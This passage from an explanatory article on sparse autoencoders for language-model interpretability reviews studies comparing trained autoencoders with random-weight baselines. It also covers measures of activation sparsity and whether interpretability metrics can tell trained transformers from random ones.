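| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
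| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on probing. The causal editing test replaces some of the latents for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". It then checks whether this changes the language model's output about the fact in question (the country) but not about other facts (the language spoken there).

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what activates each latent and another predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one (the abstract gives 87%). With a frozen encoder, the predictions were right more than 70% of the time for only about 30% of latents.

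They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The second claim is well supported, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline comes close on every test, and the main comparison uses the best baseline for each test. The trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, better one-latent probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20.

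The baselines are also only partly random. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains its encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and probing and descriptions depend mostly on when latents fire. Its fixed decoder directions were also drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. When they were drawn uniformly from all directions instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

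The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length free to point anywhere else. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature, while a soft-frozen latent could learn to reach about 0.6. Raising the minimum cosine similarity to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.637 and 0.681.

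I find the frozen encoder the most informative of the three, because it fixes the directions that latents respond to. It did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on descriptions and probing, though its probing results were still far better than guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

On some layers, a failed autoencoder can score close to a fully trained one on causal editing, so similar scores there show little about either. On one such layer of Llama 3 8B, a frozen JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, while the fully trained version scored 0.527.

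The evidence that an L0 of about 200 is right for Gemma comes partly from probing, yet an autoencoder with a random decoder does almost as well as a trained one when probed with a single latent. Probing can still show that one L0 is better than another for finding concepts, but not that the latents are correct at the L0 where probing performance peaks.

### Network, input data or training objective?

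A TopK autoencoder would normally reach its chosen L0 even on pure noise, so L0 alone is evidence about the training setup. Learning about the activations requires testing whether a few latents reconstruct them better than they would reconstruct noise.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure sparsity using sparse coding, which fits a dictionary and coefficients directly, without an encoder. They first tested several measures on synthetic data. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the number of active features and failed to distinguish sparse data from vectors with random directions and widely varying lengths.

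They preferred L1 divided by the largest coefficient, and a variant that also includes the reconstruction error. Code C from earlier, with one latent at 10 and fifty at 0.1, has an L0 of 51 but scores 15/10 = 1.5 on the first measure. Both measures tracked the correct answer well up to about 20. The "correct" answer was half the number of active features, because the features' strengths varied evenly between 0 and 1. A perfect count of active features would be twice the "correct" answer, so part of the overestimate may come from this definition.

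On the token embeddings of several small language models (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), the preferred measure was much lower than for Gaussian noise. In four versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, every layer was sparse by this measure, with the first and last layers the sparsest. The comparison with noise is only partial evidence of sparsity, because standard Gaussian noise varies equally in all directions, unlike real embeddings. Vectors that vary mostly in a few directions can be easier to reconstruct without being sparse. Deng and colleagues also warn that their measures may fail when features far outnumber dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. This may have happened with the data that had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

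Even if activations are easier to reconstruct than noise, their structure could come from the text instead of from anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders, mostly with k = 32, on each trained model and on three versions with random weights. In the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread. In the second, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

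L0 couldn't differ between these versions because k fixed it. Reconstruction was similar for trained and random models in many settings, and often much worse for the control. Scores for descriptions of the latents showed the same pattern. To produce these scores, a language model described a sample of latents, then used each description to identify the tokens that activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance.

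The simplest explanation starts with sparse structure in the text. If an embedding is a sum of a few features, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The dictionary has changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so a random layer of this kind preserves the sparsity. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that an autoencoder could reconstruct the output with sparser codes than it needed for the original noise. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in random transformers.

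Other experiments did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores differed between the two in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that most words are.

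An earlier version of their paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title is about the metrics, and the paper states that its results don't show autoencoders failing to learn meaningful features from trained models. That narrower claim fits the data better, because one of their measures did distinguish trained models from random ones. They measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract things. In random models it tended to stay low, which means many latents detected only one token or a few.

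A sparse code that reconstructs well can therefore be evidence of structure in the activations, but that structure may already be in the text. Attributing it to what the network has learned requires finding a difference between the trained network and the same architecture with random weights. In these experiments, the clearest difference was in what the latents responded to.
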